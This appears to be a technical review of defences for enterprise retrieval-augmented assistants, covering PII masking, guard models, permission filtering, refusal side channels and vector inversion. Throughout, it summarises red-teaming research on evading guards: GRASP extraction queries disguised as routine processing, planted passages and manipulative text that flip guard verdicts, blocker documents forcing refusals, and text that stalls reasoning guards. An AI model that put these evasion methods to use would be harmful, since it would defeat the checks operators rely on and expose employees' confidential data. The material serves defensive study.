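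These figures use labels that Hsu and Berlin produced with GPT-5 Mini, following their own definitions. The dataset's original labels counted a string of digits as a passport number, for example, even when nothing in the sentence mentioned a passport. The same output from Cisco's detector had 24% recall on social security numbers under the original labels and 92% under the new ones. Operators should therefore ask how the test data was labeled when a vendor quotes a recall figure.

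Detection also varies by language. On items in this dataset where both sets of labels agreed, Cisco's detector found every credit card, Social Security and tax number in English but only about 65% of those in Hindi and Telugu. Hsu and Berlin themselves advise against relying on such a detector alone.

Some of a company's most sensitive identifiers aren't personal data in the usual sense. *PlanTwin* (2026) notes that redaction tools often miss field-specific identifiers and passwords in code or configuration files. A detector can't distinguish the code name for a planned takeover from an ordinary word unless someone configures it to flag that name.

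Masking can hide information that users need, such as the names in a personnel file that an HR adviser is reading, and still leave sensitive details exposed. In *ReCoPII* (2026), masking everything the detectors flagged hid at least part of 96% to 99% of the mentions that should have stayed visible, and failed to fully hide 13% to 14% of those that should have been masked. When GPT-4o mini chose what to mask, given three examples, the share wrongly hidden fell to 28%, but the share wrongly exposed rose to 24%.

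In other collections, users don't need the names. *RAGAL* (2026) describes a government agency's support assistant that passed 20 of 27 checks before a second round of masking and 23 afterwards. The model had been copying a previous beneficiary's identifiers from old cases in its index into new drafts. Once those identifiers were masked, it wrote a placeholder instead. The test was small and results varied between runs, so the gain may be partly luck, but masking evidently didn't ruin the answers.

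Removing a name doesn't always hide a person's identity. Everyone in a warehouse can identify "the supervisor responsible for the unloading bay on 12 March", but no pattern for detecting personal data matches that phrase.

### GRASP under runtime monitoring

Song and colleagues ran GRASP, their attack that presents extraction as routine data processing, against seven defences of the kind operators use in production. The target was the Enron email graph with GPT-4o mini as the answering model:

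| Defence | What it was set to stop | Queries blocked | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0% | 63.5% | 68.9% | 66.1 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | Harmful content in general | 0% | 62.2% | 68.5% | 65.2 |
| GPT-4o mini as judge | Attempts to extract the graph | 19.4% | 52.9% | 50.8% | 51.8 |
| Trained classifier | Queries resembling four earlier attacks | 25.9% | 47.4% | 49.0% | 48.2 |
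| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | Harmful content, prompt attacks and graph extraction | 61.3% | 53.1% | 42.3% | 47.1 |
| Similarity filter | Records only weakly related to the query | – | 45.9% | 40.3% | 42.9 |
| Personal-data masking | Names, email addresses, usernames and account names | – | 41.3% | 39.8% | 40.5 |
| Rate and repetition limits | Fast or repetitive querying | – | 63.9% | 66.5% | 65.2 |

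The moderation service blocked nothing, because a request to process some records contains no harmful content. The trained classifier separated extraction queries from ordinary ones with 100% accuracy in validation, where the extraction queries came from four older attacks, but it blocked only about a quarter of GRASP's queries. As with PIGuard, a perfect score on familiar examples was a poor predictor of performance on unfamiliar ones.

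Precision, recall and F1 each fell by 25% to 29% with this classifier. That is roughly what would happen if it blocked every query about a quarter of the targets and none about the others, who would remain as exposed as before. The averages alone aren't enough to confirm this.

Bedrock's score of 47.1 comes from a modified attack. The opening lines of GRASP's usual query triggered Bedrock's defence against prompt injection, so Song and colleagues left them out for this test. They give no score for the original query, which Bedrock would presumably have blocked more often. The modified query may also work less well when nothing blocks it. The change seems fair as a security test, since an attacker who gets refusals can also rewrite a query, but it makes direct comparison with the other rows unreliable.

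Bedrock blocked 61.3% of queries, but GRASP kept more than two-thirds of its F1 score. On average, about four of the ten queries per target got through, and without monitoring, GRASP did nearly as well with three queries as with ten.

The similarity filter and the masking worked best. Both act on the retrieved records, so they don't depend on detecting that the query is an attack. Song and colleagues tuned them so that the measured quality of ordinary answers fell by less than 7%, which limits how much they can remove. A legitimate question about the supervisor needs the same records as the attack. The masking also covered only people and accounts, so a relation between a firm and a project could pass through with neither name masked.

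### Rate limits and repeated attempts

Song and colleagues limited each user to ten queries a minute and blocked any query whose wording overlapped more than 80% with another in a window of five. Their simulated attacker stayed within both limits, and F1 fell by less than one point. GRASP needs at most ten queries per target, so a limit of ten a minute hardly slows it.

A rate limit does more against bulk copying. At ten queries a minute, an attacker can send 250 queries in 25 minutes. A cap of 50 queries a day would make the same attack take five days and would rarely affect an employee who asks 20 questions a day. But it would still allow three GRASP queries about each of 16 people every day.

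A filter that blocks individual attempts has a similar weakness. If it stops each attempt independently with probability d, the chance that at least one of n attempts gets through is

1 − dⁿ

If a filter stops 95% of attempts and the attempts are independent, an attacker who makes ten attempts has about a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of getting at least one through. To lower that chance to 5%, the filter would have to stop about 99.5% of attempts. In practice, attempts are rarely independent. Ten copies of one query may all fail for the same reason. An attacker who learns from each refusal can have a better than 40% chance of success.

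The operator can also learn from a refusal. If the software suspends an account at the first detection, the attacker must get past the filter on the first attempt, which lowers the chance of success from 40% to 5%. But with a 1% false-alarm rate, an employee who asks 20 harmless questions a day has an 18% chance of being suspended each day. Suspending after the third alert in a day cuts that to about 0.1% but raises the attacker's chance of at least one success to about 14%. Employees whose work involves suspicious-looking language would still be suspended more often than average.

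These calculations assume a filter that catches most attacks. The intent check that Qi and colleagues tested was ineffective against IKEA, an attack that uses ordinary-looking questions, so there would be few alerts to count. Suspension also does nothing against an outsider who plants documents, because ten emails can come from ten different addresses, none of which belongs to a user of the assistant.

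## How guardrails add weaknesses of their own

Each guardrail is another component that processes untrusted text and confidential records. A guard model that screens the company's email for planted instructions has to read them, and one that screens answers for personal data has to receive that data. Many guardrails are also language models, with much the same weaknesses as the model they protect.

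### Harmless passages that change a verdict

She et al. tested whether harmless text can change a guard model's verdict. They took 6,795 harmful queries from seven public test sets and used keyword search to find five Wikipedia passages for each. Five guard models then judged every query twice, once alone and once with the passages. Meta trained three of them, Llama Guard 2, 3 and 4, as guards. The other two, GPT-oss-20B and GPT-oss-120B, are general-purpose OpenAI models that the researchers prompted to act as guards.

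The main measure is the flip rate, the share of cases in which the passages change the verdict:

flip rate = (cases where g(x) ≠ g(x_RAG)) / (all cases)

Here g is the guard's verdict, x is the query, and x_RAG is the same query with the retrieved passages. A negative flip occurs when adding the passages changes a correct verdict to a wrong one. For a harmful query, this means the guard flags the query alone but classifies it as safe with the passages.

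The flip rate on queries averaged 10.9% and ranged from 3% to 24% across the guards. On average, 72% of a guard's flips were negative. To test the guards on answers, She and colleagues had eight language models write 54,179 responses, and each guard judged the same response with and without the passages in the query. The flip rate averaged 8.4% and ranged from 5% to 15%. The researchers labelled 150 of these flips by hand and found that 64% were negative.

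The averages hide large differences between guards, and between queries and answers for the same guard. Llama Guard 4 had the highest flip rate on queries, and about 90% of its flips were negative. With the passages present, it newly missed about 22% of the harmful queries and newly caught about 2%. On answers, it was the steadiest of the three Llama Guards. GPT-oss-20B was the second most robust guard on queries but the least robust on answers. Operators should therefore test a guard on the kind of text they plan to use it on, whether queries or answers.

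In tests on 1,569 harmless queries that sound dangerous, the passages also flipped the guards' verdicts in about 14% of cases, but only 33% of those flips were negative. The researchers suggest that harmless encyclopedia text makes guards more likely to label a query "safe", which corrects some false alarms but also causes guards to miss some harmful queries. An operator who tracked only false alarms would conclude that the passages had improved the guard.

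A single passage caused most of the flips. GPT-oss-20B's flip rate on answers rose from 12.4% with one passage to 15.5% with eight, and the other guards' rates rose by at most 1.5 percentage points. But extra passages made some guards' flips more one-sided. The share of Llama Guard 4's flips on queries that were negative rose from 55% with one passage to 95% with ten.

The relevance of the retrieved passages had a modest effect. Replacing them with random ones lowered flip rates on answers by 1.4 to 2.6 points for four of the five guards, but Llama Guard 4 flipped more often on queries. An embedding-based retriever generally lowered the rates but did not eliminate flips.

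These tests used at most ten passages, so they don't rule out a stronger effect in very long prompts. *LongGuard* (2026) examines how well guards detect harmful text hidden in contexts of up to 32,000 tokens. It reports that detection can recover without retraining the guard, though with some overhead.

General improvements helped little. Setting GPT-oss-120B to reason at length lowered its flip rate by about 0.5 points on queries and 1.5 points on answers. At the same setting, GPT-oss-20B ran out of tokens before reaching a verdict in about 20% of cases. A prompt that told guards to ignore retrieved passages reduced flips on answers for all five guards and on queries for three, but for four of the five it raised the share of query flips that were negative.

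She et al. tested how guards judge harmful content, not whether they can decide if a user is entitled to an answer, so the 10.9% flip rate does not measure how often confidential information would leak. The result also applies only when an operator sends retrieved passages to the guard, which operators usually don't do.

### With or without the documents

Keeping the documents away from the guard avoids these flips, but then the guard can't determine whether the haulage firm's 12% discount comes from a public price list or a confidential contract. If the guard receives the contract, it may also receive text written by an outsider, in the supplier email that the retriever returned with the contract.

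*MAS-Guard* (2026), a design for systems of AI agents, offers a partial solution by giving each checker only the part of an event it needs. For example, one checker receives the user's latest message and looks for attempts to manipulate the assistant. Another looks for live instructions in the text a tool returns.

In a RAG system, a checker could examine each passage separately, so that a planted email couldn't affect the verdict on a personnel file. But a checker that compares an answer with confidential passages would still need to read both. An operator who copies the design should also look for events that no checker covers, because MAS-Guard allows them. It is unclear whether checking passages separately would protect confidential answers, since *MAS-Guard* describes checks for manipulation and unwanted actions.

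### Guards that follow the text they check

Planted text can also target the guard directly. The paper that introduced Llama Guard warns that the model "may be susceptible to prompt injection attacks".

*Same Attack, Different Judge* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight guard systems on the same manipulated texts, with 100 cases per test. The systems included OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, and JEV, a commercial judge that returns only probabilities. On harmful requests, blunt instructions to the guard reversed at most 6% of any system's blocks. Text that recast the request as a question about motives reversed 56% of GPT-6 Astra's blocks and 9% of JEV's, although allowing such a question isn't necessarily a mistake.

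Phishing detection is closer to the company's problem, because the guard has to weigh many details of an email. One misleading statement in the text made Llama Guard 3 miss 62% of the phishing emails it had flagged before. When the emails contained false claims about earlier checks, JEV let through 19% to 29% of those it had previously flagged, although the same kinds of claim had reversed none of its blocks on harmful requests. So limiting a guard's output to a few numbers doesn't stop the text from influencing those numbers.

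In *Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text*, Kanwat (2026) retrained a small guard and cut the success rate of one family of attacks from 75% to between 0.8% and 1.6%. An attacker who could read the retrained guard's scores still got past it on 47 of 50 items. On 26 of those 47, ordinary harmless text was enough, which fits the drift towards "safe" that She et al. found.

Operators can also combine the verdicts of several different models. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports attack success of 39.4% against committees of three models, 26.8% against five and 19.3% against seven. Attacks on one open model also worked on another 50.5% to 62.6% of the time, so the models don't fail independently. The models tested were general-purpose judges rather than RAG guards, and a committee of seven needs seven model calls for each check.

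A third remedy is to send uncertain verdicts to a person. In one of Li and colleagues' tests, an attack softened 19 of JEV's 79 verdicts against harmful requests, and seven of those requests passed. JEV's confidence scores were low for all seven, so a confidence threshold would have sent them to a reviewer. However, JEV flagged 27% of harmless requests, compared with 9% to 17% for the general-purpose models. The harmless requests came from a set designed to resemble harmful ones, so ordinary office questions would probably be flagged less often.

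A guard's prompt also affects how well it resists attacks. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey, cites a benchmark of 15 attacks and 12 models in which changing only the prompt template shifted robustness by up to 40 percentage points. An operator who rewrites a guard's instructions, even to fix an unrelated problem, should retest the guard against attacks.

### What a refusal gives away

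Suppose the buyer asks whether the warehouse supervisor has received a disciplinary warning, and the assistant replies that it can't discuss disciplinary records. When the buyer asks about the site manager, the assistant says it found nothing. The different replies suggest that only the supervisor has a disciplinary record.

If one employee in ten has such a file, and the guard refuses for 95% of those who do and 5% of those who don't, a refusal raises the probability that the supervisor has one from 10% to about 68%. The guardrail's refusals therefore make membership inference possible.

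A filter that blocks answers containing protected text has a similar weakness, because each block confirms that the answer contained protected text. *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (2023) describes how an attacker could use such blocks to recover private keys in a simulated case. It also measures a leak from a filter that removes duplicate images from training data. The attacker planted one altered copy of each target image and worked out whether the filter had removed it. This identified 98% of the targets that were in the training set, with a false-alarm rate of 0.01%. Without the filter, the best attack found 6.3%, even with eight planted copies. These results are for image classifiers, but they show that a protective filter can greatly increase leakage.

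A model can reveal a protected value while refusing to disclose it. In tests from *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026), models revealed a protected value in 52 of 895 adversarial trials, and 27 of those 52 answers were refusals that quoted the value. An evaluation that counted every refusal as safe would have missed more than half the leaks. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of RAG protection research, likewise warns that suppressing an answer does not necessarily prevent disclosure.

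The obvious remedy is to give the same reply when the user is not allowed to read a file and when no file exists. *PAGE-RAG* (2026) proposes using refusal for both missing evidence and access limits, though it describes the use for access control as preliminary. The replies should also take about the same time, since a guard that blocks a finished answer responds later than a search that finds nothing. None of these studies measures how much a uniform reply reduces what an attacker can infer.

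An assistant may reply "I don't know" because its search missed the relevant record, not because a control withheld it. *MemArena* (2026) tested whether personal assistants withhold facts from people who shouldn't receive them. In 71.5% of the 4,202 responses that kept the secret, the assistant said it didn't know, and it explicitly refused in only 0.7%. In the one system whose searches the researchers could audit, the relevant record was missing from the top ten results for 76.7% of the protected questions. When models received the right records directly, they disclosed the secret in 75% to 99% of cases.

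Uniform replies also inconvenience honest users. If the HR adviser's permissions are out of date, she won't learn that she needs to request access. Man, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *FORK*, measured this trade-off for a guardrail that checks the actions of AI agents. Their attacker reads every refusal and adapts. These results are for Qwen3-Next-80B as the agent and Qwen3-32B as the guard:

| Refusal message | Successful attacks | Legitimate tasks completed under attack |
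|---|---|---|
| Fixed text | 30.3% | 58.6% |
| Explanation under hand-written rules | 39.3% | 60.1% |
| Explanation after training against an adaptive attacker | 31.1% | 68.4% |

Hand-written rules for safe explanations raised attack success by nine percentage points and legitimate users' task completion by less than two. The trained guardrail had also learned to make better decisions, so its messages can't account for all of the improvement in the last row. However, in a separate test with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the guard, Man and colleagues kept the learned decisions and changed only the message. Replacing fixed text with learned explanations raised the share of completed tasks from 60.1% to 86.1%, while attack success stayed at about 22%.

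An attack here counted as successful if it caused a harmful action, not if it leaked a document. A message that safely helps an agent repair a payment could still reveal that a file exists, so a RAG operator should prefer a fixed message unless leakage tests support using a more helpful one.

### Planted text that blocks legitimate users

An attacker may try to make the guardrails block legitimate answers. An outsider could send the company an email written to trigger a guardrail and to be retrieved for questions about sick leave. Whenever the retriever returned that email, the assistant might refuse to answer.

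*Machine Against the RAG* (2024) shows that one planted "blocker" document can make a RAG system refuse to answer a chosen query. The most effective blocker documents were easy to detect, and the paper leaves open whether one document could block a whole class of questions.

Suo, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Hoist with His Own Petard*, planted text that triggered the answering model's trained refusals. They excluded questions that the system already failed to answer. With one planted text per question and no access to the retriever, these were the shares of questions refused:

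| Question set | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 79.3% | 94.7% | 97.1% |
| Natural Questions | 25.4% | 68.6% | 68.7% |
| MS MARCO | 24.6% | 44.8% | 58.4% |

Retrieval failures explain little of GPT-4's lower refusal rate on Natural Questions. Even when the retriever returned the planted text, GPT-4 refused only 26.8% of the time. All the models tested are old, and newer ones may be better at ignoring an irrelevant passage. Suo and colleagues also tried rewording questions, filtering by perplexity, removing duplicates and retrieving more passages, and found some of these defences insufficient.

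Those refusals came from the answering model, but separate guards have the same weakness. *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (Zhang, Xiong and Mao, 2024) describes text of about 30 characters that made Llama Guard 3 block over 97% of user requests. The attacker needed the guard's parameters, which are public, and a way to change the prompt template on the user's computer. If a guard reads retrieved passages, an outsider might be able to cause the same blocking by putting such text in an email, but this is an inference from the design.

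Account suspensions could make the harm worse. If the operator suspends a user after three alerts in a day, one planted email could lock out an HR adviser who asks three questions about sick leave. Attributing alerts about a passage to its source document instead of the user would avoid this and help the operator find the email. Dropping the flagged passage and answering from the rest would also keep the assistant available, but none of these studies tests either remedy against an attacker.

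*Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) proposes adjusting the answering model's internal representations to address its refusals. An operator who uses a model through a provider's interface usually can't do that.

Planted text can also stall a guard that reasons before it decides. *From Shield to Target* (2026) reports that such text made guards use 13 to 63 times as many tokens and made delays up to 148 times as long in complete agent systems. At that maximum, a half-second check would take 74 seconds. One planted document could slow other agents that shared the guard.

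The operator has to choose what happens when a check doesn't finish. An attacker who can stall the guard can bypass it if the software lets unchecked text through, or stop the service if the software blocks that text. The choice matters even without an attacker, because a guard can fail to finish checks on its own, as GPT-oss-20B did.

A strict token limit restricts the resources a stalling attack can use up, but it doesn't resolve the dilemma. A guard that outputs only a label gives an attacker no reasoning to prolong. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) reports that one such small classifier matched a much larger reasoning guard at moderating harmful content. The test didn't cover confidentiality or attempts to stall the guard, so the protection against stalling is an inference.

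### Copies for the guard provider and the logs

*No Free Lunch with Guardrails* (2025) notes that OpenAI's moderation service, Azure Content Safety and Amazon Bedrock Guardrails are hosted services. The operator's software has to send them the text to check, so a company that runs its answering model in-house might still send every answer to an outside provider.

Checking retrieved passages sends the provider far more text. At five passages per query, 10,000 queries send it 50,000 passages, many of them repeats. Some passages never contribute to an answer, so the provider may receive parts of a disciplinary letter that no user sees. If a committee of models from several providers did the checking, each provider would receive the same parts of the letter. Requests may also pass through intermediaries. In Li and colleagues' experiments, a commercial relay carried requests to all five general-purpose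 judges.

The operator's own guard logs can hold another copy of sensitive text. If the software stores the full text behind each alert, a detector for personal data will fill the log with personal data. An analyst who reviews alerts may then read personnel files they have no permission to open. Deleting a document from the RAG index also doesn't remove any copy in the log.

These risks follow from where the text goes, but none of the guardrail studies here measures how much confidential text providers or logs keep, or how often it leaks from them. The operator's contract and settings determine what a particular provider may store.

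A company that runs the guard on its own computers doesn't need an outside provider. Li and colleagues did this with Llama Guard 3 and Prompt Guard 2, and others can also run the small classifier in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*. However, a local guard may detect less. In *CourtGuard*, Wu and Maslowski (2025) had local models argue for and against each prompt before another model judged it. This caused fewer false alarms than using a single model but was generally worse at detecting injections.

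If the company still needs a hosted guard, it can mask names and account numbers before sending the text, although detectors miss some of them and masking may remove details that the guard needs. The software can log the time, the verdict and a document identifier instead of the text, and delete entries after a fixed period. An analyst with the right permissions can then open the document. The identifiers should be random numbers, because a file name such as "final warning, warehouse supervisor" would reveal sensitive information even to someone who can't open the letter.

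## Permissions and other controls that do not depend on recognising an attack

GRASP got past filters that looked for attacks because its queries resemble ordinary work. A permission filter checks the user's identity against the list of people who may open each document, however the question is worded, so it doesn't need to recognise an attack.

*Securing the Agent* (2026) examines systems shared by several tenants, customers or departments whose data must stay apart. Without a permission filter, retrieval leaked another tenant's data in 98% to 100% of probes.

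### Filtering before or after the search

Suppose the company's index holds 100,000 chunks and the buyer is allowed to read 5,000 of them. The software can search only those 5,000, or it can search everything and then discard the results the buyer is not allowed to read.

Filtering afterwards leaves gaps in the results. If permission were unrelated to relevance, an average of 0.5 of the top ten chunks would survive, and about 60% of searches would return nothing. The software would have to fetch about 200 chunks to end up with ten. Han, Chakraborty and Mehrotra (2026), in *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing*, express this cost as an inflation factor:

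λ = ⌈chunks in the index / chunks in the index that the user may read⌉

Here λ is 20. In practice, a buyer mostly asks about contracts, so more of the results would survive.

Checking permissions after the search is risky because restricted text has already left the database. *Protection Is Not One Event* cites a test in which this design exposed unauthorised context in 86.1% of queries. The share of answers that leaked restricted text may be lower, since the software can still drop a chunk before the model reads it. But a single bug between the search and the check would be enough to reveal that chunk.

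The filtered results can also reveal that a hidden document exists. If a search about warehouse warnings normally returns ten results and the buyer gets nine, a hidden document probably ranked among the ten. *Plaintext Recovery Against Post-Filtering Access Control* (2026) describes far more damaging attacks on two systems of this type and calls the architecture inherently brittle. The attacks work best for someone who can send arbitrary queries directly to the database. RAG users normally go through an application, and the paper leaves open whether an attacker limited to an application's fixed query forms could still recover text.

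Filtering is safer when the database does it through row-level security, which hides rows from users who may not read them. The main advantage is that it doesn't rely on every developer remembering to add the filter. The test evidence is weaker. In one test that *Protection Is Not One Event* cites, row-level security cut leakage between tenants from 0.2% to zero over 1,000 queries. That is a difference of about two queries, and zero leaks in 1,000 is still compatible with a true rate of up to 0.3%.

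A separate index for each group of readers completely prevents the leak through filtered results, but a file that six roles may read must be stored in six indexes. Han and colleagues propose a compromise that groups chunks by the exact set of roles that may read them, then copies or merges groups within a storage limit. In tests with one role per query, searches ran 2.2 to 5.6 times faster than with SIEVE, an earlier method.

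The merged groups contain chunks that some roles are not allowed to read, so the software still has to filter their results afterwards. An operator worried about that leak should keep the most sensitive groups separate, even where merging them would save time.

### Permissions that are out of date or too generous

A filter can work correctly and still apply outdated permissions, because RAG software often copies each file's list of readers into the index. If the software updates that copy only at night and an HR adviser moves to the purchasing department at 9 a.m., she can still search personnel files until the next update.

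Checking every chunk against the original file system would be slow, but the software can use the copied list for the search and then recheck only the ten chunks it is about to put in the prompt. This catches permissions withdrawn since the list was last updated. It doesn't find files the user has just gained permission to read, which is a smaller problem.

*Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a review, also recommends rechecking permissions before retrieved content reaches the model. It further suggests basing the decision on the user's intent and the sensitivity of the content, which brings back the difficulty of judging a query by its wording. *ARBITER* (2025) has a language model judge what each role may see, but concedes that its performance must improve before anyone could deploy it. *Protection Is Not One Event* reports an F1 of 89 for ARBITER and 93 to 94 for a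 simple fixed filter.

Many assistants connect to the database through one shared service account that can read everything, and the application adds a filter for the current user to each query. *The Stochastic Deputy* (2026) notes that with 12 tools and 15 tables, developers have up to 180 places to forget the filter, and each omission lets one tenant read another's data without producing an error.

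The paper's remedy is to remove the account's access to the underlying tables and give it only filtered views of them. A query that tries to bypass the filter then fails. The operator has to create a view for every table that needs one, and changing a live database may require approval from several people. Databases with built-in row-level security make this easier.

Overshared files are probably the most common problem, and no change to the assistant fixes them. Microsoft says Copilot only shows users data they already have permission to view. But John (2026), in *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke*, notes that many employees can open files nobody meant them to see. Some sites are open to all staff, some files have public links, and old group memberships may go unchecked for years. Microsoft calls oversharing one of the most common risks when companies introduce Copilot.

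Employees could always have found these files, but it might have taken days of searching. Michael Bargury, co-founder of the security company Zenity, told John that his firm had seen many cases in which AI agents gave employees important information they shouldn't have had. Zenity sells monitoring for such agents, and Bargury gave no numbers. It is still plausible, as he argues, that companies relied on the difficulty of searching to deter curious staff, and that an assistant removes that difficulty.

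### When Copilot summarised confidential emails

Some access rules restrict the assistant as well as people. In Microsoft 365, a company can label an email confidential and set a rule that Copilot must not process it, even for a user who is allowed to read it.

In January 2026, Microsoft found that Copilot Chat was not applying this restriction to emails in users' Drafts and Sent Items folders. ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails* reports that a code error caused the problem and that Microsoft later deployed a fix worldwide. The inbox appears to have been unaffected, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot*, although sent messages may quote the emails they answer.

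Microsoft said nobody gained access to information they weren't already authorised to see. A notice about the bug appeared on an NHS England IT support page. *Microsoft Copilot Chat exposes confidential emails of users* (Shrivastava, 2026) cites a BBC report in which the NHS said the emails had stayed with their authors and no patient data had been exposed.

The system therefore failed to keep confidential email out of the prompt, but did not leak it to other employees. The failure still mattered because a user can paste a summary into another document without noticing that it came from a confidential email. An attacker who plants an instruction in another retrieved message can also steal only what is in the prompt, so including confidential email puts it at risk. In the demonstration Tran and colleagues cite, Copilot exposed a deleted document, which was a more serious failure because the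 owner had tried to remove it altogether.

Operators can produce the same result without any bug. In *Stop Copilot Summarizing Confidential Files with Purview DLP*, Bertram (2026) warns that a file can have a "Highly Confidential" label while no rule tells Copilot to act on it. Even with a rule in place, the things that can still leak include citations, file titles and files that users upload to a prompt. The title of the warehouse supervisor's disciplinary letter may be enough to reveal the disciplinary action to a colleague.

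### Who may read a summary

Permission filters usually apply to documents, but a RAG system also stores data derived from them. A chunk's vector comes from one document and can inherit its permissions, but an entity description or community summary can draw on dozens of documents, which may have different permissions.

Suppose a model writes a summary of three files. Employees A and B may read the first, B and C the second, and only B the third. The summary may contain facts from all three, so its readers should be the people who can read every source:

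{A, B} ∩ {B, C} ∩ {B} = {B}

If the software allowed anyone who could read at least one source, A and C could both learn facts from files they can't open.

The same rule gives an awkward result for the three emails about the March delivery. The dispatch clerk and the site manager may read the first, the site manager and the shift leaders the second, and HR and the supervisor the third. Nobody may read all three, so the graph's description of the supervisor, which combines them, should have no readers, even though every sentence in it came from an email that somebody may read.

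GraphRAG loses much of its value under this rule. If an employee has a 90% chance of being allowed to open each file, independently of the others, their chance of being allowed to read a summary of 20 files is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. For 50 files it is about 0.5%. Real permissions are less random, and a warehouse manager may have access to nearly everything about the warehouse. But one disciplinary letter among 50 delivery reports would restrict the whole summary to people who may read that letter.

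An operator has several ways round this, and each one costs something:

- **Leave restricted files out of the graph.** This is simple, but users with permission lose the overview that GraphRAG was supposed to give them.
- **Write a summary for each set of readers.** In the example, A needs a summary of the first file, C of the second and B of all three. The model processes five file texts instead of three. Ten roles could in theory require 1,023 different summaries, though most combinations of roles would never occur.
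- **Combine records when a user asks.** The software stores a separate description for each source and joins only those the user may read. Prompts get longer, and global search has no ready-made summaries to work from.

All three depend on knowing which documents each record came from. Without that information, a filter can miss blocked wording, as happened in He's test on building regulations. Wrong labels are nearly as bad as missing ones, and *Protection Is Not One Event* cites defences for combined vector and graph retrieval that remained vulnerable when 5% to 10% of the documents' metadata labels were wrong. None of these studies measures how well GraphRAG answers questions when every summary follows the intersection rule.

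Hidden relations can also affect results without appearing in them. Microsoft GraphRAG favours well-connected entities, so a supervisor with ten confidential relations may rank higher than one with none. To prevent this, the software would have to count each entity's connections separately for each group of readers.

Some systems cache answers so they can reply faster when another user asks the same question. If the cache identifies an answer only by the question's wording, the buyer could receive an answer written from the HR adviser's files. Before reusing an answer, the software should check that the new user is allowed to see its sources. It should also delete the cached answer when someone withdraws access to a source.

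### Recovering text from vectors

The vector store needs as much protection as the documents, because an attacker can train a model to turn vectors back into text, an attack called embedding inversion. An operator might overlook this risk because a vector looks like a meaningless list of numbers. Vec2Text, the best-known method, guesses the text, embeds the guess and corrects it to bring its vector closer to the stolen one.

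*Protection Is Not One Event* reports a test in which Vec2Text's reconstructions scored 83 out of 100 on BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences match the original. Encrypting the vectors in a way that preserves the distances between them lowered the score to 12.

Inversion works much worse on some texts. In another test cited by the survey, reconstructions of clinical notes scored only 0.009 out of 1 on ROUGE-L, a measure based on the longest matching word sequence, even though the vectors were unprotected. The standard attack model performed poorly on medical language, but an attacker could train a better one on medical text. A low score after adding a defence is also little evidence that the defence works if the attack failed without it.

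Deleted vectors may remain vulnerable because many vector databases only mark them as deleted and leave them in the index until the next rebuild. The survey cites a study in which text reconstructed from such vectors scored 0.207 on ROUGE-L. Changing the encryption keys periodically, which made old vectors unreadable, reduced the score to zero. An operator who deletes the disciplinary letter should therefore ask when its vector is removed, as well as when searches stop returning the letter.

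Some designs try to build permissions into the vectors. *Isolation Is Not Confidentiality* (2026) describes schemes that transform or rotate the vectors differently for each access policy, so that a query matches only documents under the same policy. This reduces the need for a separate filter, but it doesn't make the vectors secret.

A simple rotation shows the difference. It keeps the distances between vectors unchanged, so search still works, but an attacker who obtained enough original vectors along with their rotated versions could calculate the rotation and undo it for every other vector. For 768-dimensional vectors, 768 suitable pairs would be enough. This follows from linear algebra and is not a measured attack on any of these schemes.

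### What encrypted retrieval proves

The encryption scheme of Zhou and colleagues protects both the chunks and their vectors in storage. In the main version, the software derives the first chunk's key from the user's master key, and each later key from the one before it. Every record also contains the encrypted key and the address of the next record.

When the user logs in and asks a question, the software follows this chain and decrypts all the user's chunks and vectors. It then adds the public documents and runs an ordinary similarity search. If a user had 50,000 private chunks, the software would need to do 50,000 decryptions before it could search them all, unless it kept the decrypted copies.

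Zhou and colleagues prove that someone who sees only the stored records can't work out what they contain, provided that the standard cipher AES is secure. They also prove that a thief with one chunk's key can't calculate the keys of earlier chunks. The thief can still open every later chunk because each key leads to the next, so stealing the first key exposes the entire store.

In tests on emails, medical dialogues, legislation and financial text, ten leakage attacks and eight poisoning attacks all had a 0% success rate. The query-based leakage attacks were almost certain to fail in this set-up, because an attacker who fails to log in can search only the public documents, so no private text enters the prompt. A correct permission filter would have stopped those attacks without encryption, but encryption also protects against someone who copies the disk.

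The proof leaves out several things that matter to the company:

- **Data in use.** It assumes that keys and intermediate results stay inside a trusted execution environment, a protected area of the processor. The answering model still needs readable text, and the company has to protect that text wherever the model runs.
- **Shared files.** Each user has a private store, and everyone shares a public one. A contract that six buyers may read fits neither, so the company would have to store six encrypted copies or extend the design.
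- **Documents that a user adds.** If the buyer saves a forged bank notice, the software encrypts it with a valid key. Encryption can't show that the notice is false.
- **Changes to stored text.** In the main version, each private record contains a hash of its key, which reveals a wrong key. The hash doesn't cover the encrypted text, so on its own it wouldn't reveal that someone had altered that text.

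Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the design doesn't address the additional risks of graph retrieval and may not suit systems that compare data across users. *Protection Is Not One Event* makes the broader point that encrypting the store doesn't stop a model from quoting a retrieved passage to the person asking.

### Adding noise to an answer

Privacy-aware decoding is meant to limit that quoting while the model generates text. A language model computes a score for every possible next token and converts the scores into probabilities. The method adds random noise to the scores, concentrating on tokens it estimates are likely to reveal retrieved data.

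Suppose the correct next digit of a phone number has a score of 5 and the closest alternative has a score of 2. If the software adds independent normal noise with a standard deviation of 1 to both, the wrong digit scores higher about 2% of the time, and a ten-digit number comes out correct in about 84% of attempts. With a standard deviation of 3, the wrong digit scores higher about 24% of the time, and the full number is correct in only 6% of attempts. An HR adviser who needs the number would get errors at the same rate.

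Song and colleagues tested the method against GRASP on the Enron email graph, with Qwen3 30B writing the answers. At a setting they considered plausible for real use, the attack's F1 fell from 75.4 to 70.0, and the system's usefulness, again measured against reference answers, fell by 13.8%. Recall hardly changed (76.5% to 75.0%), so the attacker lost few real relations and mainly got more false ones. Stronger noise reduced extraction further but damaged ordinary answers more.

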